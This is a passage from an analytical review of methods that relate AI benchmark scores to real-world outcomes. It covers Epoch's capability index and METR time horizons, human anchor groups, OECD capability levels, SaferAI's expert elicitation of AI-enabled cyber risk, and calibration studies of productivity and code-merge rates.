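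The same doubt affects claims that progress has sped up. In the original data, the capability of the leading systems rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. METR's data also suggest an acceleration in 2024, which seems to corroborate the finding, but Lewis argues that both series could share a measurement artefact because designers create benchmarks in response to existing systems. The detection method also produces false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

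### From capability to time horizon

Ho and colleagues also mapped capability to METR's time horizons, which have a natural unit. For the systems with both a capability estimate and a METR horizon, they fitted a line to a random 60% and tested it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They do not state how many systems they used, but they describe 13 as around half. That implies roughly 26, with 16 for fitting the line and 10 for testing it. The R² was 0.85, but with only ten test systems, a squared correlation of that size has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.96. The relation is clearly positive, but its strength is uncertain.

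Individual benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had at least five systems in common with METR's data; the other 20 had fewer. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten systems. For SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, R² was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. That result is surprising because METR's tasks are also largely software work, and it shows how unstable comparisons across so few systems can be.

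According to the equation, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 5 ECI points, which agrees with the figure Epoch gives for the time of the index's launch. The equation predicts a horizon of 181 minutes for GPT-5, whose capability is 2.65, while METR's estimate is about 137 minutes.

The random split tests interpolation, because the held-out systems are scattered among the fitted ones. A harder test would fit the line to older systems and predict the horizons of newer ones, which is the kind of extrapolation that forecasting requires. At the average rate of 0.55 units a year, capability would reach 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert their forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

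That figure is hard to interpret. At a capability of 4.4, the equation gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published figure appears to count all 168 hours in a week, even though time horizons measure working time. An error of just 0.1 units in capability also changes the predicted horizon by about 45%, even if the line stays straight beyond the data.

### Human groups as anchor points

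The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the scale easier to interpret by adding people to it. In the first of two studies in 2026, it collected human scores from the literature and entered each group in Epoch's data as if it were another AI system. The groups' capabilities then follow from their scores in the usual way:

| Human group | Estimated capability | Scores in the lab's table |
|---|---|---|
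| Average Human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

On this scale, Domain Experts matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 was the strongest system at 2.81. The lab concluded that leading systems had passed Average Humans in late 2022, Skilled Generalists in early 2024 and Domain Experts in 2025. It extended the trend in a straight line and forecast that these systems would reach the Top Performer level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

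Each anchor depends on very few scores, and some are weak evidence. The Skilled Generalist's score of 40% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, came from one computer science student. The figure for PRBench Finance measures how often experts agreed with each other rather than how well they did on a test. On GPQA Diamond, the Skilled Generalists' 21.9% is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four options, but it still counts as evidence of a particular ability level because the curve starts at zero.

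The Top Performer anchor is the most fragile. It combines the scores of the best player on GeoBench, a test of recognising where pictures were taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist scored 90% on MATH problems of all levels, but the lab entered this score for the hardest level only. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves more than 90% of MATH 500, a sample of these problems, yet it is about two units below the Top Performer, so the anchor's high position probably comes mostly from GeoBench. The forecast interval of ten months reflects little of this uncertainty.

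Combining the two mappings gives a time horizon of about two hours for a Domain Expert and 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, for a Top Performer. These figures are rough because the lab's version of the scale differs slightly from the original. But a difference in scores on mathematics problems and a geography test cannot support such a large difference in the length of jobs people can do.

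The order of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the lab included. It removed eight of the 38 because they are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. With all 38, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. The method measures difficulty by how AI systems perform, so solving visual puzzles raised ordinary people's scores a lot. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, and the groups had too few tests in common to correct the comparison.

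The lab then estimated some of the missing scores itself. This moved most expert groups back above the Average Human, whose capability still seemed too high. The lab chose the benchmarks partly so that their difficulty for humans would match their difficulty for AI, so the sensible order in the table is not independent evidence that one scale works for both humans and AI.

One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, so AI systems cannot have surpassed them in any general sense. The lab also warns that benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long stretches of work, so its comparison is limited to well-defined technical questions.

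### Four skill axes instead of one

Differences between AI systems had already suggested that a single number was not enough to describe capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, while Gemini systems tended to show the opposite pattern. These reversals are much larger when people are included in the comparison.

A single scale cannot represent two test-takers whose ranking reverses from one benchmark to another. Suppose a person scores 88% on a set of puzzles and 12% on a science exam, while an AI system scores 12% on the puzzles and 88% on the exam. The person would have to be above the system on the scale to fit the puzzle scores and below it to fit the exam scores. Separate scales for puzzles and science can fit all four scores exactly, with the person at 2 for puzzles and −2 for science, and the system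 at −2 for puzzles and 2 for science.

In its second study, which it wrote at the end of August 2026, the lab therefore gave every system and human group four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score is:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))

The guessing floor c is fixed in advance for each benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The nonnegative loadings a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights for each skill. Because the formula adds the skills, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a test requires all its skills at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge.

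The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that most clearly define them:

- Fluid Intelligence, mainly abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, with GPQA and FrontierMath among its benchmarks
- Agentic Capabilities, for benchmarks in which a system works through long tasks
- Legacy QA, mostly older question-answering tests

### Sparse scores and ordering priors

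The lab used more benchmarks than before and counted each reasoning setting of an AI system as a separate test-taker. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and loadings can explain so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the software produced different sets of axes.

The lab added two priors, which are assumptions that guide a Bayesian model alongside the data. The first is a strict ordering of human groups, in which a Domain Expert must be at least as good as a Skilled Generalist on every skill, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The lab imposed no order between a Top Performer and a committee of experts. The second is a mild assumption that each release in a family of AI systems improves on the previous one, with a larger gain after a longer gap. The data can override the second prior but not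 the first.

To compare versions, the lab estimated how well each would predict a score that it had not seen. The measure adds up the logarithms of the probability densities that the version assigned to the actual scores, so a higher total is better:

| Version | Shortfall from the final version | Solutions found by repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1,000 ± 33 | one |
| Three axes, both priors | 191 ± 14 | two sets of axes |
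| Four axes, no priors | 107 ± 18 | two sets of axes |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 109 ± 17 | two sets of axes |
| Four axes, both priors | 0 | one set of axes |

Most of the improvement came from the additional axes. The human ordering alone did not improve predictions, and the further gain appeared only when the lab added the expectation about successive releases. The comparison also puts the one-axis version at an unusual disadvantage, because it includes the puzzles that the lab removed when it used a single scale for its own estimates. Still, the gap of 1,000 is about 30 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that one axis leaves out real structure in these scores. It does not show that the four axes would predict future systems or performance at work.

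### Two answers from ten runs

All ten runs of the final version agreed on the axes, but four of them gave different positions to the human groups and, on the Agentic Capabilities axis, to 18 older or smaller AI systems. Both solutions described the scores equally well. On average, the four runs placed the human groups 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.71 units higher on Fluid Intelligence than the other six did, with almost no change on Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning.

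The lab used the six runs for its main forecasts, which extend the recent trend of record-setting systems:

| Axis | Six runs | Other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Leading systems are probably above the Average Human. They reach the Domain Expert in spring 2027 and pass the Top Performer by mid-2028. | Leading systems are still below the Average Human. |
| Agentic Capabilities | Leading systems are just reaching the Skilled Generalist and pass the Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027. | Leading systems will soon have passed every human group. |
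| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Leading systems have already passed every human group. | The human groups' positions are almost the same. |

The first study's single forecast of October 2027 has therefore become several dates, depending on the skill. Switching between the two solutions moves these dates by a few months to several years. How often runs settle on a solution can depend on where the software starts its search, so the first solution's majority of six runs does not mean it has a 60% chance of being right. Decision-makers should treat both solutions as possible until better human data can distinguish them.

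The Agentic Capabilities axis needs such data most, because its human groups are based on only a handful of measurements. The strict ordering keeps these groups in a plausible sequence but does not set the distances between them, which determine the forecast dates.

The clearest result comes from a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, on which the best AI system scored 80.9%, compared with 43.3% for specialists with doctorates. Even this result needs a narrow interpretation because, according to the lab, such tests mainly reward recall across a whole field, which is only part of doing science.

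People still appear to lead on the Legacy QA axis, but the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores from systems released after mid-2024. The current estimate therefore comes largely from the priors, and the lab excluded this axis from its forecasts because of the missing scores. Running the old tests on current systems would fill the gap at little cost, though it might only show that these systems are at the ceiling.

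### The OECD's described levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relates AI to human ability through written descriptions of levels rather than a statistical scale. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, cover nine areas, including problem solving, creativity, language, social skills, vision and the handling of objects. Each area has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Experts place the best current AI at the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

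On Epoch's scale, a system matches a benchmark's difficulty when it scores 50%, whereas to reach an OECD level it must reliably do everything in that level's description. The OECD's levels are also ordinal, because they mark qualitative differences rather than equal steps.

OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* uses expert judgement rather than a formula to relate benchmark scores to levels. Experts consider which part of a level's description a test covers, how relevant the test is and whether its results are convincing. They also use competitions and studies of individual systems. A core group of 30 specialists helped to develop the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

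Benchmarks are most useful for the middle levels, where standard tests often exist. Many of the upper levels describe abilities that nobody has tested properly, so the experts estimated AI performance without solid measurements. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests. The OECD can include those two areas only by relying on expert judgement, and the published levels do not show how much of a rating rests on measurement rather than opinion.

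The scales also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts, which the OECD lists as a problem to fix. AI at the same level in two areas may therefore perform differently relative to people in each.

In the beta edition, the OECD places AI between levels 2 and 3 across the nine indicators. It finalised these ratings in November 2024, before the release of GPT-5 and later systems, so they are a poor guide to current capability. It planned a first update for early 2026, but its indicators page still showed the beta edition that July. The OECD plans to release the full version once it has considered feedback and developed a procedure for regular updates.

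*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) builds on the scales by mapping the indicators to occupations. It finds that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. The OECD has also planned a regular expert survey on abilities that public benchmarks do not cover, and a workshop to identify levels that need new tests. Development of those tests would begin in 2027.

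## Expert judgement where no outcome data exist: SaferAI's cyber risk studies

Health economists can fit a mapping because the same patients answered both questionnaires, and METR times people on the tasks it gives AI systems. Nobody has comparable data on cyberattacks. Such a dataset would have to record which AI system each attacker used, how that system scored on a benchmark, and whether the attack worked. But attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

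SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, instead asks specialists what each level of benchmark performance would mean for attackers. This is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining numerical judgements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants.

SaferAI's researchers published three papers on the approach in 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) reports a pilot on a single step of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the full method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies that method to nine kinds of attack.

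### From a list of tasks to a curve

SaferAI calculates the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probability of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Analysts first use historical data and expert review to estimate a baseline for every factor, which is its value in a world without useful AI.

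They then choose a benchmark for each factor and rank its tasks by difficulty. Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from security competitions, includes the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which serves as the measure of difficulty. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, such as by estimating how long a person would need or by repeatedly picking the easiest task left. SaferAI then combined the four rankings by adding up each task's positions, and a security expert ranked some of the tasks as a check.

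Analysts pick about five evenly spaced tasks from the ranking as anchor points. If two of them test the same skills, the analysts swap one for a neighbouring task. For each anchor point, experts estimate what the value of the factor would be if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve. They should assume that the system solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails on harder ones.

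The experts follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert makes a first estimate alone, discusses it with the others, and then revises it alone. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. Each estimate has four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within the range.

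Analysts turn each set of four numbers into a distribution, using the beta distribution for probabilities and the PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. The PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b. With a most likely value m, its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. The analysts then run a simulation that repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. This produces a distribution of total damage at each anchor, and the analysts interpolate the values between anchors.

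### The pilot

The pilot covered the probability that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware. In an earlier study, professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%. The experts considered five Cybench tasks with solve times from 7 to 330 minutes, spending 15 minutes on each in a two-hour online workshop.

Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. They excluded two of the seven for misreading the question, so the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from only five people. The experts worked in two separate groups with identical materials. Their published answers give these averages after discussion:

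| Solve time of the hardest task | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a system that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that puzzles are isolated problems while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use AI tools well. The groups differed over what the benchmark measures, so more precise scores would not have resolved that disagreement.

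Discussion helped one expert in Group B, who lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. But it also made estimates within each group converge. Group B's two remaining experts gave identical final answers for each of the last three tasks, and Group A's final answers for the hardest task were 70%, 70% and 75%. The two groups' averages for that task differed by 34 points. If SaferAI had run only one group, the close agreement would have looked like good evidence for an estimate far from the other group's.

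Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others were unsure whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. The later method settles this with its nine-out-of-ten rule.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

For the later study, SaferAI approached 43 security experts and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Each expert estimated ten factors at five anchors, making 50 estimates per round. To save effort, SaferAI skips factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more, which have little room to rise.

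The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities spread further apart as tasks got harder, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may simply be because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Even with that limit, individual estimates of one probability in the pilot varied much more for the hardest task (38% to 75%) than for the easiest (25.5% to 30%).

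The distributions depend on both the experts' best guesses and the ranges they give. An expert whose best guess is far from the group average would reasonably give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern by calculating the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and their distance from the group average. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the group was right. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with an average of 0.38, so some experts' ranges were almost unrelated to how much they disagreed with the group.

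Some answers also appear to be mistakes. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, perhaps without noticing it, and another gave the same answer at all five anchors for one factor. Each of the nine experts accounts for a ninth of the simulated draws, so a single mistake can noticeably affect the result.

### Simulated experts

Human experts needed weeks or months to produce estimates for one kind of attack. For the other eight, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with descriptions of five imaginary security specialists. Each simulated expert analysed the benchmark task, made an estimate and reviewed it for overconfidence. SaferAI used only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

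Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human estimates for the ransomware case. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors in quantities multiply, so if the simulated values for attackers, attempts and damage were each 54% too low, the total would be about a tenth of the human figure. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total damage than the simulation did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

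The simulated experts' estimates were also closer together than the human experts' were. All five simulated experts are the same model with different instructions, so the closeness may not reflect real agreement. In earlier tests, their estimates resembled those of the more cautious human experts, so using them effectively favours one side of the disagreement in the pilot.

For two of the nine kinds of attack, the model's estimates implied that AI available in late 2025 *reduced* the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean by itself. Suppose the baseline number of attacks has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 200 (invented numbers). Its PERT mean is 48. If a simulated expert raises the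 most likely value by 10%, to 22, but gives a range of 15 to 40, the mean halves to 24.

### Reading a value between the anchors

Suppose that a benchmark has 40 tasks and that experts have estimated the probability of a successful attack at five anchors. All the numbers are invented, and the baseline is 25%:

| Rank of the hardest task solved | Solve time | Experts' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
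| 4 | 5 minutes | 27% |
| 12 | 10 minutes | 30% |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 38% |
| 28 | 120 minutes | 55% |
| 36 | 480 minutes | 70% |

A new system solves every task up to rank 24, which has a solve time of 60 minutes. The simplest rule is a step function, which rounds down to the nearest anchor and gives 38%. Drawing straight lines between anchors gives a higher estimate, which depends on how the distance between tasks is measured. Rank 24 is halfway between ranks 20 and 28, so measuring by rank gives 46.5%. Measured in minutes, 60 is a quarter of the way from 40 to 120, which gives 42%. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of time is an equal step, 60 minutes is 37% of the way, which gives 44%.

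An analyst can also fit one smooth S-curve to all five anchors:

P = 0.25 + (C − 0.25) / (1 + e^−(a + b·x))

Here x is the rank or the logarithm of the solve time, and C is the highest probability that AI help could produce. With C set to 1, the analyst converts each estimate to log-odds and fits a straight line to obtain a and b. The curve comes within four percentage points of every anchor on either scale. If x is the solve time in minutes, the curve misses the fourth anchor by 18 points, so it is not usable on that scale.

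The table compares the rules in three situations. In the middle column, the analyst hides the fourth anchor and tries to predict it from the other four. The last column extends each rule to the benchmark's hardest task, at rank 40, with a solve time of 24 hours:

| Rule | System at rank 24 | Hidden anchor (experts: 55%) | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | 38% | 38% | 70% |
| Straight lines, by rank | 47% | 54% | 78% |
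| Straight lines, by minutes | 42% | 44% | 110% |
| Straight lines, by log-minutes | 44% | 52% | 82% |
| S-curve, by rank | 44% | 52% | 80% |
| S-curve, by log-minutes | 42% | 50% | 87% |

The choice of rule moves estimates between anchors by up to nine points, which is about the same as the gap between the pilot's two groups on the middle task and much less than their gap on the hardest one. Any analyst can easily test a rule by hiding an anchor and checking whether the rule reproduces the experts' judgement there. Here the test counts against the step function and plain minutes, but it doesn't show whether the experts were right.

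Extending straight lines in minutes past the last anchor gives an impossible probability. The S-curve avoids this, but its result depends on the assumed ceiling, C. Lowering C from 1 to 0.8 makes the curve by rank fit the anchors slightly better and reduces its estimate for the hardest task from 80% to 73%. The estimate by log-minutes falls from 87% to 76%. The five anchors stop at 70%, so they cannot show where the curve levels off, and the analyst has to ask the experts about the ceiling directly. Ranks also cannot be extended beyond the benchmark's tasks, while solve times can be extended to longer tasks.

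The three SaferAI papers use different rules for scores that fall between anchors. The pilot fitted a smooth Bayesian curve, which gives less weight to anchors where experts disagree, and the method paper illustrates interpolation between anchors. When placing actual AI systems, the later study rounds down to the nearest anchor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks in Cybench's online collection, which has two more than the original set. The human experts' anchors were at ranks 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38, so SaferAI assigned the system to the anchor at rank 11, although rank 20 is more than two thirds of the way to the next anchor.

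Murray and colleagues tried three ways of converting Sonnet 4.5's results into an anchor and found them almost perfectly consistent. With the human experts' anchors, all three led to rank 11. This agreement came partly from rounding, since one method stopped at tasks under 21 minutes and the other two reached a 45-minute task. For a finer estimate, an analyst can divide the probability between two neighbouring anchors in the model, which gives the same average as linear interpolation between them.

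### When systems solve tasks out of order

The question put to experts assumes that a system which solves a hard task also solves all the easier ones. The pilot paper defends this for Cybench by noting that AI systems rarely solve a puzzle with a long solve time while failing those with short ones. It cites tests by the UK and US government AI institutes, in which each of five models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with solve times up to 32 minutes, but only a few of the longer tasks. These results support the assumption as a rough tendency, with exceptions among both the shorter and the longer tasks.

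Murray and colleagues warn against relying too much on solve time as a measure of difficulty. A puzzle may take long because it is tedious rather than difficult, and the solve time comes from the fastest team rather than a typical one. In an appendix to the later study, they also say that a system which solves a 40-minute task should not be expected to solve every shorter one, although their experts had to rely on almost exactly that expectation.

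Some experts in the pilot evidently did not assume that a system that solves a longer task can also solve a shorter one. Under that assumption, their estimates could not fall as the tasks got longer. One expert lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% between the 42-minute and 123-minute tasks, explaining that the longer one was more tedious and needed less creativity. Another went from 35% to 32%. These experts seem to have judged the usefulness of the task itself. The simulated experts sometimes made the same kind of reversal, even though their instructions stated the assumption.

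On BountyBench, the difficulty ordering was a poor guide to which tasks an agent could solve. The best result SaferAI had was for OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, running the o3 model. It found five of the flaws within three attempts each, at ranks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, where rank 1 is the easiest. To convert this into a single level, SaferAI added up the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks. The agent had solved only two of them, and had not solved the task at rank 14, which SaferAI used as the anchor for its simulated estimates.

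Counting solved tasks, as SaferAI did for Cybench, would have put the agent at rank 5 instead. For the human estimates, Murray and colleagues chose an anchor that they place at rank 13 in the text but at rank 16 in their list of selected tasks. If the rank of 16 is right, the anchor would be too hard under their own rule, and the agent would drop to the anchor at rank 3.

They call the procedure imperfect and acknowledge that it credits systems with some tasks they fail. An analyst could instead report both the level up to which the system solves nearly everything and the level of the hardest task it solves. For this agent, the first would be below the easiest task and the second would be at rank 41. That range covers most of the curve, which accurately reflects how little we can infer from a single rank when a system's performance is this uneven.

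### One benchmark for each factor

Each factor depends on a single benchmark, even when it involves several abilities. SaferAI generally uses Cybench for factors involving cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those closer to real software. Neither tests persuasion or negotiation, which also matter in many attacks. In the ransomware study, experts disagreed strongly about the step in which attackers obtain money. Many found it hard to infer from a system's performance on security puzzles whether it would be good at negotiating a ransom.

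Estimates also rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task for factors tied to BountyBench than for those tied to Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to its factors, or because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty. Murray and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not ask for estimates of the same factor on both benchmarks.

They reply mainly that adding benchmarks would require many more estimates. With two benchmarks and five anchors on each, an expert would have to make 25 estimates per factor instead of five, or 250 per round for the ransomware case. Murray and colleagues propose combining several benchmarks into one latent ability, much as Epoch does for its index, and asking experts about that ability instead. This would mean fewer questions, but experts may find "a system with an ability of 150" harder to picture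 than a concrete task.

For now, the studies break factors into smaller parts, each of which one benchmark can cover. This helps when the parts match the tasks well, but it requires more judgements. The method paper also warns that experts may imagine different attack routes when estimating narrow parts, so that the combined result doesn't describe any realistic attack.

### No outcomes to check against

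SaferAI has no observed values to compare with its predictions, so its checks test whether the estimates are sensible and consistent.

In one check, the researchers changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities and the reasons given for them, then sent the list to a security expert for review. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert and covered only baseline values, for which historical evidence exists. In another check, simulated estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench differed by at most 3.6 percentage points for AI systems with known scores on both. The same model produced both sets of estimates, so any error in its assumptions about attackers would have affected them equally.

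Murray and colleagues accept that different methods can agree and still all be wrong. They defend expert judgement by arguing that the alternatives are limited. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, are expensive and impossible to run for some kinds of attacker. They can also only test systems that already exist, while experts can at least consider ones that haven't been built yet.

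They also propose tests that the mapping could fail, such as publishing predictions before an uplift trial begins, or checking security companies' data for large predicted effects. For instance, one of their models predicts a substantial rise in the number of certain ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Finding no rise would count against the model more than finding one would support it, because AI capabilities, defences and criminal habits all change at the same time.

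Until such tests exist, SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers them more suitable for comparisons, such as which step of an attack deserves more protection. Comparisons are safer than exact numbers only if the errors are similar on both sides. The simulated experts' estimates were close to those of human experts for probabilities but far lower for quantities, so that difference would affect a comparison between an attack's probability of success and its volume.

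### After the top anchor

SaferAI placed AI systems on its curves in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks on which Anthropic tested it. It solved nearly all the tasks with solve times under 21 minutes, half of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. On BountyBench, the Codex agent succeeded five times, a rate of 12.5%, and the public leaderboard already lacked results for newer systems. METR's time horizons for the leading systems have grown several-fold since then, so the positions on the curves almost certainly understate what current systems can do. Anyone applying the curves now should first rerun both benchmarks and record the result for each task.

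If the curve never falls, the experts' estimate at the top anchor is a minimum for any system that reaches it. In the invented example, any system beyond rank 36 would give attackers at least a 70% chance of success, according to the experts. The curve would still apply to weaker systems, including openly available models that criminals can run without a developer's safeguards.

SaferAI's hardest Cybench anchor ranks 38th of 42 tasks, so a system can also reach the top anchor without solving the whole benchmark. The remaining four tasks could show whether a system is well past that anchor, but nobody has asked the experts what solving them would mean.

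Extending the curve requires a harder benchmark and another round of expert estimates. If the experts also reassess one or two of the old anchors, analysts can see whether the new estimates are consistent with the old ones or opinions have shifted. Some shift is likely, because the baseline describes attackers without useful AI and the models leave out how defenders respond to AI. A criminal group's chance of success at a given anchor may therefore change even if the AI system stays the same.

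## Checking a mapping against real outcomes

SaferAI asked experts to estimate outcomes that nobody had measured. When researchers can measure outcomes, they can calibrate the mapping directly by choosing AI systems with different benchmark scores, recording what each one achieves in real work, and fitting a curve to the results.

### What direct calibration requires

Each AI system adds one point to the curve. Testing more people with the same system makes its point more precise, but it doesn't show how the outcome changes with the score. A calibration study therefore needs several systems across the range of scores, including some near the top. Researchers should assign people or tasks to systems at random, so that the best workers don't all end up with the best system. To measure uplift, the study also needs a group that works without AI.

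Newer systems usually score higher on almost every benchmark, so almost any benchmark will correlate with an outcome that improves over time. To find out whether a particular benchmark adds information, researchers need to compare systems of similar age that score differently on it.

The final step is to fit the curve without some of the systems, preferably the newest, and use it to predict their outcomes. Data from another setting provide a harder test, as they do for health mappings.

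*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) came close to this design. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. The participants did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report, and experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Task time fell by about 8% for each year of progress in the models. It fell by about 6% for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

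On tasks that required only analysis and writing, the quality of the models' own answers rose by about half a grade with each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.35 whether it was weak or strong, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. With the strongest models, participants would have received higher grades by submitting the model's answer unchanged. A mapping based on the models' own answers would therefore have predicted an improvement in assisted work that did not occur.

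This flat relation may not hold in other work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports a trial with 300 professional translators. A tenfold increase in computing power made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

Merali related outcomes to release dates and computing power, not to benchmark scores. Researchers could use his data to plot outcomes against the models' benchmark scores, but with 500 people in 14 groups, each group has only about 36. The models also had no tools beyond a chat window, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

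### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. It scores an AI system's patch, or proposed change to the code, by running automated tests. Maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch, also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. A system that scores 60% may therefore produce patches that maintainers would merge for far fewer than 60% of the problems.

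METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small, initial comparison on other problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches itself, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. It estimated that the four passing patches would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work each. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per problem.

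The 38% pass rate supports METR's time horizon as a measure of passing tests, since the horizon implied a success rate of about 50% on one-hour tasks and these problems were slightly longer. But the horizon did not indicate that every patch would need more work.

METR (2026) then recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI systems had written for 95 problems, along with 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for the maintainers' strictness.

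Acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores after the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. When it checked this assumption, it found an acceptable patch for only one of 27 problems, though it had not chosen those patches at random.

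The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end of that range.

METR also used both standards to calculate time horizons:

| AI system | Patches that passed the tests (about 95 problems) | 50% horizon, tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
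|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
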